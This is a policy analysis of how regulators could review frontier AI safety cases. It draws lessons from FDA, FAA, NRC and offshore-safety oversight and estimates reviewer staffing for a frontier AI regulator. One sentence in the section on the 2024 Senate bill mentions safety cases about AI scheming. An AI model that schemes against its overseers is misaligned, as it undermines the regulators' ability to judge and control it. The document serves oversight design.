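The interviews are limited because they took place after the crisis, when everyone knew which risks the supervisors should have pursued, and included no comparison with examiners who worked off site. But the staff were criticising their own workplace, which makes their account more credible than a similar complaint from a rival agency.

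The problem they described was mainly one of incentives, even for examiners who didn't want a job at the bank. An examiner who sees the same people every day and depends on them for information has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Agarwal and colleagues' results on job moves are of little help here, because they tested whether hopes of future employment influenced examiners, not whether daily contact made them deferential. The examiners they studied also came and went, while the New York teams stayed.

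Outside evaluators embedded at AI developers are in a similar position, and may depend even more on the developers' goodwill. A regulator could limit how long a reviewer works with one developer, or have a colleague who never visits the company read the findings. The European evidence suggests that such distance has a drawback. A new reviewer will be less attached to the developer's staff but will also know less about its systems.

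Rotating some members of a team at a time may therefore be better than replacing everyone at once, but none of these studies tested that arrangement. The ECB's teams come closest to it, since they combine local supervisors with a head from another country.

### Separating safety from promotion

When the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988, Britain's Department of Energy both enforced offshore safety and promoted oil and gas production. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended moving safety enforcement to a different body, and the Health and Safety Executive took it over in 1991.

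The United States had a similar arrangement until 2010. Its Minerals Management Service leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The government then broke up the agency, and by October 2011 separate organisations handled leasing, revenue and safety.

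Both reforms removed an incentive to put production ahead of safety, but they came with other changes. Britain introduced offshore safety cases and gave the new regulator more inspectors, while the United States tightened its drilling rules and hired more staff. Nobody can say how much of any later improvement came from the separation alone. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon found that the old agency's staff lacked the training and technical expertise to keep up with deepwater drilling. A new agency with the same staff would still have been unable to judge a difficult well, even without the conflict of interest.

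Separating safety review from industry promotion helps with an engineering argument when officials understand the danger but have a reason to overlook it. The government institutes that test AI models are in departments with an interest in the industry's success. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the department that promotes the country's AI sector, and its American counterpart belongs to the Department of Commerce. If a government gave either institute the power to refuse a licence, its reviewers would work in the same department as the officials responsible for attracting AI companies.

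## What protects a reviewer's finding from deadlines and superiors?

A regulator can approve a safety case even after a specialist finds a serious fault in it. A manager may overrule the specialist, a deadline may arrive before the disagreement is settled, or the objection may never reach the person who decides. Regulators have several ways to prevent this, including signed reports, written reasons and formal appeals. They have published much more about how these protections work than about how often the protections change a decision.

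### Disagreement inside the FDA

*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined the FDA's published reviews of all 174 new drugs it approved from 2011 to 2015. The reviews of 42 drugs (24%) contained at least one recorded disagreement. Most of these disagreements were about the terms of approval, such as safety warnings, follow-up studies or the wording of the label. Staff disagreed about whether to approve 12 of the drugs (7%).

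Only 18 of the 155 disagreements were between reviewers in the same field. The rest were between reviewers in different fields or involved managers. The table shows the roles that most often took part in disputes over approval, leaving out the smaller disciplines.

| Role | Disputes over approval | Disputes in which they opposed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reviewers | 6 | 5 |
| Statisticians | 4 | 3 |
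| Cross-discipline team leaders | 8 | 4 |
| Division directors | 9 | 1 |
| Office directors | 5 | 0 |

The researchers studied only approved drugs, so the table makes directors seem to overrule specialists more often than they do. A director who opposed a drug, whether independently or because a specialist had persuaded them, could usually stop it, and a stopped drug would not appear in the table. The table therefore can't show how often a specialist's objection succeeds.

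An objection that fails to stop a drug may still change the terms of its approval. The FDA required follow-up studies or a plan for managing risks in 11 of the 12 cases where staff had disagreed about approval. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) followed the same 174 drugs on the market. The FDA later took safety action, such as adding a warning, on 38% of the drugs that reviewers had disagreed about and 62% of the others.

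Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreement led the FDA to deal with some risks before approval. The disputed drugs did carry a boxed warning from the start more often (48% compared with 31%). But a drug that already has the strongest warning leaves the FDA less to add later, so the lower figure for later FDA action doesn't prove the disputed drugs turned out safer.

### How the FDA approved aducanumab

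The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021 is the best-known case of its leaders setting aside a specialist objection. The manufacturer, Biogen, had stopped both main trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure. With more data, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, while the other still showed no benefit. Managers in the FDA's neuroscience office found the positive trial persuasive and looked for reasons the other had failed. The FDA's statisticians thought the failed trial cast doubt on the positive one.

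In November 2020, none of the 11 members of an outside advisory committee voted to accept the positive trial as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. The FDA then used a different route, accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes something in the body that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease.

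The FDA's leaders had therefore approved the drug on grounds that the statisticians' main objection did not address, without refuting the statisticians. This can be legitimate, since the law provides for accelerated approval, but it also gives a superior an easy way around an inconvenient finding. Similarly, a developer whose safety case fails on one argument might persuade a regulator to accept another that the specialists have examined less closely.

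RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, reports that critics accused the FDA of breaking its own rules of evidence, and that the agency soon narrowed the group of patients named on the label. The decision was also unusual. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, reports that the FDA usually follows its advisory committees and tends to be more cautious than they are when it departs from their advice.

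Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 before completing the trial that might have settled the dispute, so nobody knows whether the managers were right about its benefits. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* describes growing concern that such decisions undermine the staff's expertise and lower morale.

### Engineers overruled at the FAA

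In its 737 MAX investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found three cases in which FAA managers rejected their own engineers' advice on Boeing aircraft. Its report gives only part of the managers' reasoning, so it is better evidence of what they decided than of why.

Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the committee that a colleague had proposed enclosing the 787 Dreamliner's lithium batteries in a steel container to hold in any fire. The managers did not support the idea and left the decision to the Boeing staff who certified work on the FAA's behalf. Those staff accepted the batteries without a container.

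In January 2013, batteries on two Dreamliners produced fire or smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and required a steel battery container vented to the outside. Ali Bahrami, who had run the responsible FAA office, said at a hearing that his staff had done their best with the knowledge available. His statement is a fair defence of the battery standards as a whole, but it does not explain why the managers had turned down the container.

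A second dispute was about the cable that moves the 737 MAX's rudder. FAA rules require manufacturers to minimise the danger from an engine that breaks apart and throws out fragments. In 1989 such fragments cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, and 112 people died in the crash landing. The FAA warned Boeing in 1997 that new engines on the 737 would require reassessing whether its controls were protected well enough.

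In 2016, FAA managers proposed to let Boeing show compliance without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree, which triggered a formal safety review. A panel of four engineers and two managers concluded in January 2017 that the proposal did not meet the rules' minimum requirements, and the four-member board overseeing the review agreed. In all, at least 18 FAA officials, including four managers, advised against the proposal.

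The manager responsible replied that the FAA had considered the advice and followed all its rules and procedures, but he did not answer the engineers' technical argument. The MAX crashes show that following procedure doesn't guarantee a safe aircraft, but neither crash involved the rudder cable, so we can't tell from them who was right about it.

The third dispute began in late 2018, when Boeing decided that the 787's wings no longer needed a copper foil that protects the fuel tanks from lightning. It built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA had agreed. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

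Bahrami, by then head of aviation safety, said Boeing could build what it liked at its own financial risk, because it could not deliver the aircraft without approval. One FAA official thought that financial risk was the problem, since Boeing could argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars. Another employee objected in writing that delivery schedules should not influence safety decisions. Bahrami said he first heard of the dispute in November 2019, when the committee raised it, about eight months after his agency had overruled its engineers.

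Some warnings never reached the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the function involved in both 737 MAX crashes, activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about the test but did not report it, because no rule specifically required them to. Anyone who reviews on a regulator's behalf should be required to report serious doubts to the regulator and have a direct way to do so.

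These cases may have discouraged other staff from speaking up. In a survey of FAA safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 49% of respondents said they did not report concerns because they believed nobody would address them. Yet 69% said they felt comfortable reporting safety issues, so some evidently felt able to speak up but expected nothing to be done. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and they may have been the most dissatisfied.

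### Deadlines and industry fees

A deadline can also weaken a finding without anyone overruling it. A reviewer who notices a problem in the last week must either ask the regulator to miss its target or settle for less evidence than they wanted. The FDA's voucher programme, which aimed to complete reviews in one or two months, left reviewers even less time to look into such problems.

The FDA accepted its main deadlines under a 1992 law that let it charge drug companies fees for reviews. In 2008, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors reported that approvals had clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved at that point had more safety problems later. FDA staff challenged the data. Carpenter's group corrected some of it but stood by the conclusion.

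The result is plausible but uncertain. The FDA withdraws few drugs for safety reasons, so a few cases can greatly change the estimate. Difficult applications also take longer to review, so a drug with unclear risks may get a late decision and have safety problems afterwards even if the deadline did not affect the quality of the review. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* describes the link between deadlines and the quality of decisions as only potential.

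The effect of the fees is even harder to isolate. They paid for more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Economists have disagreed about whether the drugs they approved became less safe. The same law brought in the fees, the extra staff and the deadlines, so comparing drugs approved before and after 1992 can't show whether dependence on industry money made reviewers more lenient.

A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, which limits any direct reward for approval. But the agency must renegotiate its fees and targets with the industry every five years, which gives its managers a reason to meet the targets. A regulator could weaken this pressure by letting the lead reviewer pause the review deadline when a specialist raises a serious new doubt.

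### Signed reports and written reasons

The simplest protection is for each specialist to sign a separate report. If a lead reviewer merges everyone's work into one document, they can reduce an objection to a cautious phrase or leave it out. MacGregor and colleagues could count the disagreements at the FDA because its reviewers had written separate reviews. They worried about the agency's plan to publish a single integrated review instead, because readers might no longer see who had objected. A regulator can publish an integrated review, which is easier to read, and keep the signed reports as well.

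A regulator can also require anyone who overrules a specialist to explain why in writing. The NRC's report *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) compares the agency's procedures with those of other organisations. At the FDA's drug centre, a decision-maker who goes against the recommendation in a formal dispute must write a memo giving the reasons. This rule would not have helped much in the rudder cable case, where the manager replied in writing but addressed only procedure. The written reasons need to address the specialist's argument, and the specialist should be able to respond before the regulator acts.

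### The NRC's procedure for dissent

The NRC expects its employees to take disagreements to their supervisors first. If that fails, someone who helped write or review a draft can file a "non-concurrence" before the agency decides. Once the agency has taken a position, employees and contractors can challenge it with a differing professional opinion.

Under the procedure in NRC (2023), an employee submits an objection, called a differing professional opinion, anonymously if they prefer. The office that runs the procedure consults the objector and the decision-maker, and sets up a panel of colleagues who know the subject, normally three. The panel sends its conclusions to a senior official, usually the director of an office or region, who makes the decision and gives the objector the reasons. The objector can then appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, who manages the NRC's staff,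 or in some cases to the commissioners.

The panel gives the objector a hearing from people other than their own manager, but the official who decides is still a manager, and so is the Executive Director. Employees can also go outside the line of management to the agency's inspector general, the federal office that protects whistleblowers, or Congress, whether or not they use the procedure. In the aviation cases, Bahrami learned of the lightning dispute from a congressional committee's questions.

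Staff rarely use the procedure. They had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, and the agency had decided 24 of them (NRC, 2014). The agency did not report how many of the 24 changed its position. It surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine felt that managers had heard them, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. The survey excluded anyone who had left in frustration, so these figures are probably too favourable.

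Harrison found that people who had filed objections worried mostly about whether the procedure worked, while the officials who ruled on those objections worried mostly about the time it took. Many interviewees thought the NRC should keep the procedure even if it never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. Such a procedure may be good for morale, but a regulator that wants fewer false acceptances also needs to know whether correct objections succeed.

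The NRC publishes summaries of its decisions on differing professional opinions and releases the main records if the objector asks. Publication makes it harder for a manager to give a weak answer to an objection. It may also help staff trust the process since, according to Harrison, the FDA's survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions more visible.

Publication can also expose the objector, and many staff fear the consequences of dissent. In the NRC's 2014 assessment, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. In answer to another question, 18% said they worried that filing one could harm their careers, and 46% were unsure. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes an NRC survey in which many people who had used the non-concurrence process believed they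 had suffered for it, for example through poor performance reviews or exclusion from work.

A later internal study, which the NRC released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found no conclusive evidence of widespread reprisals but warned that fear of them might still keep people silent. An employee who gets a poor review after objecting can't easily tell whether the objection caused it, and colleagues who hear about it may decide not to risk objecting.

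### What dissent costs in time

Until this year the NRC aimed to decide a differing professional opinion within 135 working days, or about six months, but did not always meet that target. An appeal could add another 77 working days. A non-concurrence typically took 59 working days. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the targets fell in March to 11 to 21 working days for a differing professional opinion and 11 to 15 for a non-concurrence. Britain's offshore regulator allows about 16 days for its own escalation process.

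Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that staff used the two procedures about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions, but that a single objection could cause a significant delay. He also said that many objections had little to do with safety. The NRC now assigns staff to work on an objection full time, checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and ranks each objection by its importance to safety. The new process took an average of 7.5 working days in two trials on non-concurrences. Two trials are too few to show whether faster decisions are as good, and the NRC had not yet tried it on a differing professional opinion.

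Freeing staff from other work to handle objections is an obvious improvement, because much of the old delay came from people doing this on top of their normal jobs. Ranking objections by importance is riskier. Some of the most valuable objections are that everyone else has underestimated a danger, and an official who shares the common view will rank them low. For example, an early objection to MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, might have looked minor.

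At the time of Harrison's report, the NRC's rules also let a manager sign a disputed document before anyone had examined the objection, if there was a "compelling reason". Harrison recommended that the manager consult the office that runs the procedure before signing. A commercial launch date should not count as a compelling reason when a regulator is about to license a product that it can't easily recall, such as an AI model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

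### When a superior should overrule a specialist

Specialists are sometimes wrong, and a regulator that always defers to them will refuse many safe systems. In the earlier example with 100 applications, the lone specialist objects to 16, 7 correctly and 9 by mistake. A manager who cannot tell which objections are mistaken should still refuse all 16 if a false acceptance does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a false rejection.

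To do better than that, the manager needs information the specialist did not have. In the invented licence application, the safeguards reviewer might object that the filters let through one kind of harmful request. The lead reviewer can reasonably overrule the objection if the capability reviewer has good evidence that the model gives no useful help with such requests. A superior may also overrule a specialist who has applied a stricter standard than the law sets, or who accepts the facts but wants less risk than the decision-maker is entitled to allow.

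None of these reasons covers a deadline or the money a company has already spent. The money Boeing would have lost by scrapping 40 sets of wings did not affect whether lightning could ignite the fuel.

When the dispute is technical, the manager can ask a second specialist in the same field. Suppose, as in the earlier example of checking objections, that this specialist upholds 90% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones. Of the 16 disputed applications, the regulator would then approve, on average, about seven of the nine sound ones and 0.7 of the seven flawed ones. This is better than refusing all 16 unless approving a flawed application does more than about ten times as much harm as refusing a sound one. A regulator of the most dangerous AI models might well decide that it does, in which case the original objection should stand until the developer has answered it.

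## How could a regulator staff the review of a frontier AI safety case?

A regulator could read a dozen frontier AI safety cases a year with about 11 people, if each round of review takes as much work as the outside review of DeepMind's case. If the regulator also tested the models itself, it could need from 26 to more than 150 people. These are rough estimates. Researchers and members of the US Congress have proposed bodies that could do this work, but they disagree about who should review the developers and what powers the reviewers should have.

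### Advice first, powers later

Buhl and colleagues suggest starting with a provisional body that only advises developers on their safety cases and gains the power to decide later. They suggest this because methods for AI safety cases are still experimental and reviewers learn the work by doing it. A government could require developers to submit their cases from the start, but withhold the power to stop a release until there was evidence of serious risk.

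A harmful model could arrive while the body can still only advise. Reviewers who have spent years helping a developer improve its drafts may also find it harder to refuse the final version. A law could limit the first problem by setting the date when the body gains its powers.

Buhl and colleagues want the body to have expertise in AI and risk assessment, time to read in depth, access to models and the power to demand information. They also recommend a check on the body itself, such as an appeals process or regular audits. Outside organisations could rerun a test for the body or write a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe. Someone writing a risk case for the invented licence application would have good reason to ask what could happen if someone stole the model's weights.

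Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine existing auditing systems in *Public vs Private Bodies* to work out which checks a government should carry out itself. The systems included those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should be directly involved in AI tests that concern critical risks and need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check a developer's governance, much of its security and its scores on standard benchmarks.

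The researchers compared who audits each industry, and they acknowledge that they did not measure how well the audits work. They count aviation among the fields with heavy public involvement, yet the FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. Under their division of labour, a private firm could also review the security part of the invented application while government staff tested the safeguards. The two reviewers who meant different people by "attacker" would then work for different organisations.

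### Where Congress might put the reviewers

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed requiring developers to get a licence before releasing the most advanced models. The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), archived by AGORA, lists four options for the licensing body. The Department of Commerce already has staff who work on technical standards and export controls. The Department of Energy has the national laboratories and long experience with classified information. A new agency could take on risks that fit no existing one. An interagency body could follow the model of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several agencies jointly review foreign investments for threats to national security.

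The think tank SCSP (2023) compared a new agency with an office inside an existing one. It thought a new agency would gather expertise in one place and stop problems from being missed between departments, but might be slow to set up and struggle to recruit and keep staff. An office could use the existing agency's experts, money and legal powers. But offices within a single agency can also fail to share information, as the FAA's did with what they knew about MCAS.

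Wherever Congress placed the work, the senators wanted AI scientists and engineers to do it with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security. Other agencies could lend these specialists. The senators did not specify in their framework who would combine the staff's findings.

In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan proposed the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for at least a year. The office could also have appointed up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on hiring, pay and dismissal. It would have had 90 days to review a model, and the under secretary in charge could have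 prohibited the model's release.

The bill combined a specialist unit with borrowed experts and made one official responsible for the decision, which would have avoided some of the confusion at the FAA. But the office would have used a standard scoring guide to review a standard evaluation, which it would have designed and the developer would have run. Standard scoring makes reviews more consistent, but it is less likely to reveal that two parts of a developer's argument contradict each other. The review would also have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a safety case about scheming would have fallen largely outside it. A developer could have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce against a refusal, but the bill provided no similar review of a doubtful approval. AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

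In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which relies more on outside reviewers. An under secretary would license and oversee independent verification organisations (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A serious gap in a safety case's argument would rarely meet that threshold.

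LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in a House committee. A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that the new office would be unprepared and underpowered. That is a guess about future budgets, but a weak office would have trouble noticing when a private reviewer had done a bad job.

Other proposals go further. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

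Two further plans would build on the Department of Commerce's existing work. A text from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the department, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends expanding the department's current model-testing centre. Both plans would save time but keep the reviewers in a department that also promotes American business.

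### How many people would the reviews take?

Suppose a regulator receives 12 safety cases a year and reviews each one twice, because the developer has to answer questions and revise its argument. If each review takes four person-months, about the effort that went into the outside review of DeepMind's case, the total is 96 person-months a year, the work of eight full-time people. If training, meetings and leave take up 30% of their time, the regulator needs about 11 people.

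Estimates from 2024 by Stein and colleagues suggest that this is possible but optimistic. Stein and colleagues expected that judging the evidence from model tests would soon take 3 to 20 people for a month for each high-risk model, and that judging its security tests would take another 1 to 3. That is 4 to 23 person-months per model, compared with eight in the calculation above.

Four person-months is probably too little for the invented application, which has three parts and would come with internal evidence. If each round takes twice as much work, the regulator would need 16 people working only on reviews, or about 23 if they spend a more realistic 70% of their time on them.

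The calculation leaves out managers, lawyers, appeals, inspections after release and later changes to approved models. If six of the 12 models each needed another four-month round of review after an update, that would add 24 person-months, or two full-time people for a year.

The largest omission is the regulator's own testing. Stein and colleagues estimated that expert attacks on a model to find dangerous abilities would take 10 to 100 people for a month. They listed other tests separately, including attempts to draw out hidden abilities with extra tools, which could take the same number of people again. The table adds only the expert attacks.

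| Work included | Person-months a year | Staff, if they only review and test | Staff, if 70% of their time is free | People needed to decide one case in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, four person-months a round | 96 | 8 | About 11 | 8 |
| Reading, eight person-months a round | 192 | 16 | About 23 | 16 |
| Four-month rounds plus testing, low estimate | 216 | 18 | About 26 | 18 |
| Four-month rounds plus testing, high estimate | 1,296 | 108 | About 154 | 108 |

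Testing therefore affects the size of the regulator much more than reading does, which helps explain why Stein and colleagues expected a large jurisdiction to need hundreds of staff. They also reached that figure by a weaker method. They took the number of public auditors per billion dollars of revenue in other industries and applied it to a $25 billion AI industry. The ratio for medical devices gave 100 to 200 people, and the one for aviation gave 600 to 900. By this method, a regulator would have to double its staff whenever developers doubled their sales, even if they released no more models. The researchers call their figures rough approximations.

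A regulator could save money by testing only the claims that matter most. It would still need access to the model version the developer plans to release. Britain's AI Security Institute lacked that access when it tried to check OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5. Some tests also require access to the model's internals. The 2024 Senate bill would have let the review office demand extra materials from developers, but would have left the required evaluation to the developers.

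The deadline also affects how many people the regulator needs. Completing both rounds in a month takes eight people with no other work. If 12 applications arrive at random over a year, about three months will bring two or more and about four will bring none, so a team of eight would sometimes be overloaded and sometimes idle. With three months for each case, fewer than three people could do the same reading, and the developer would have time to answer questions between rounds. Adding readers to meet a deadline can also make the review worse, because the work is split among more people, who then have to share what they find.

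### Hiring from a small pool

Eleven reviewers is a large number for this field, though a modest one for a government. In the autumn of 2026, METR had six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research was due to place six inside OpenAI. A regulator that hired 11 people with similar experience could seriously weaken the groups it would also want to consult.

Buhl and colleagues expect a regulator to need higher salaries than governments usually pay. Stein and colleagues found that deep-learning engineers averaged $150,000 on one job site and $182,000 on another, the highest pay in the ten fields they compared. Cybersecurity analysts averaged about $120,000. These averages date from 2024 and cover the whole occupation, so they probably understate what a leading developer offers today. But 11 people at $182,000 would cost only about $2 million a year in salaries, and tripling their pay would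 raise that to $6 million, which is little for a national regulator. Civil-service pay rules are likely to be a bigger obstacle. The Senate bill's 50 exempt posts would have easily covered the 23 readers in the table, but not a large testing staff.

Borrowing staff from developers would be quicker. Stein and colleagues suggest that the most intensive tests could involve a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer. The developer's engineers could help a regulator run its tests on an unfamiliar system, but they should not judge the results, because they expect to return to the company whose licence is at stake. Staff borrowed from a rival developer would see a competitor's secrets and might gain if that competitor were refused a licence.

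Former employees are a better source of reviewers, but they may still own shares in the developer or have close friends there. A regulator could require them to sell the shares and keep them off their old employer's cases for a fixed period. It could also make reviewers wait before taking a job at a company they have reviewed, though this would put off some applicants.

Such rules are hard for a small team to follow. If three of the 11 reviewers used to work for the applicant, only eight can review its case. Working on it for 70% of their time, those eight would need about six weeks to do eight person-months of work, even if they set every other case aside. The rules would also exclude the people who know the developer's systems best. One compromise is to let a former employee explain the systems and point out possible faults to colleagues, but have someone else decide how serious the faults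 are.

Similar rules should apply to outside contractors, including limits on other work for the developer. The regulator should choose and pay contractors itself, even if it recovers the money from developers through a general fee.

### Three ways to review the invented application

The table shows how three versions of the regulator might divide the capability, safeguards and security parts of the invented application.

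| Task | Specialist unit | Core team with borrowed experts | Cross-office panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the capability part | The unit's evaluators | An evaluator and a borrowed cyber expert | The national cybersecurity agency |
| Read the safeguards part | The unit's safeguards testers | A safeguards tester | The government's AI institute |
| Read the security part | The unit's own security engineers | A security expert on loan from an intelligence agency | An intelligence agency |
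| Look between the parts | The lead reviewer, who reads the whole case | The lead reviewer and every other member | The chair, working from the agencies' reports |
| Block approval | The head of the unit | A senior official; a specialist's signed objection stands until someone answers it | A majority or any one member, depending on the rules |

In the specialist unit, the lead reviewer would probably notice that "attacker" means a foreign state in one report and an amateur in the other. The two specialists work in the same office, so the lead can ask them that day how the two threats might combine. The unit's staff may also remember how the developer answered similar questions about its last model.

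The unit would be more likely to fail at reviewing the security of the model weights. If security takes up a quarter of the reading, it would occupy only two or three people a year. They could check the developer's locks, logs and staff vetting, but might not know what foreign intelligence services have recently managed to steal. The lead reviewer, whose background is probably in AI, would have trouble telling that the security reviewers' knowledge was out of date. A unit that deals with the same few developers may also become deferential to them over time.

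A core team could borrow people with specialist knowledge. A cyber expert, for example, might notice that a common type of attack is missing from both the capability tests and the requests used to test the safeguards, a gap that an AI evaluator could easily overlook. To notice this, the expert would need to read the safeguards part of the safety case as well as the part they were brought in to review.

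The weakness of this design is that the experts work for other organisations. An intelligence agency may recall its specialist during a major cyberattack, or forbid them to tell the team why they doubt the developer's defences. The experts may also have too little time. If the agency lends the regulator one person, the minimum in the 2024 Senate bill, 70% of that person's time would give each of 12 cases about 0.7 person-months, spread over two rounds. That might be enough to read the security part carefully, but not to read the other parts and investigate how the parts connect.

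The panel would bring in the most knowledge but would probably miss the mismatch. The chair would see favourable reports from the intelligence agency and the AI institute, and would have no obvious reason to compare their definitions of "attacker".

Suppose the intelligence agency objected that someone who stole the model could remove its safeguards. Under a majority rule, the other two members could outvote it on a question they understood less well. If any member could block approval, the objection would stand, but a mistaken objection could also block approval, as could one that had more to do with an agency's own priorities than with the model. The panel would do better to question a core team's finished report than to divide up the original safety case. Its members could then ask whether the team had assumed the same attacker in its security and safeguards findings.

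For this application, the core team has the best chance of finding both faults, provided the regulator permanently employs its lead reviewer and AI specialists and borrows only the experts it can't recruit or keep busy. The regulator would need a written agreement with each lending agency that covers the expert's hours for the whole case, names a replacement in advance, and states which team members are cleared to hear the expert's reasons.
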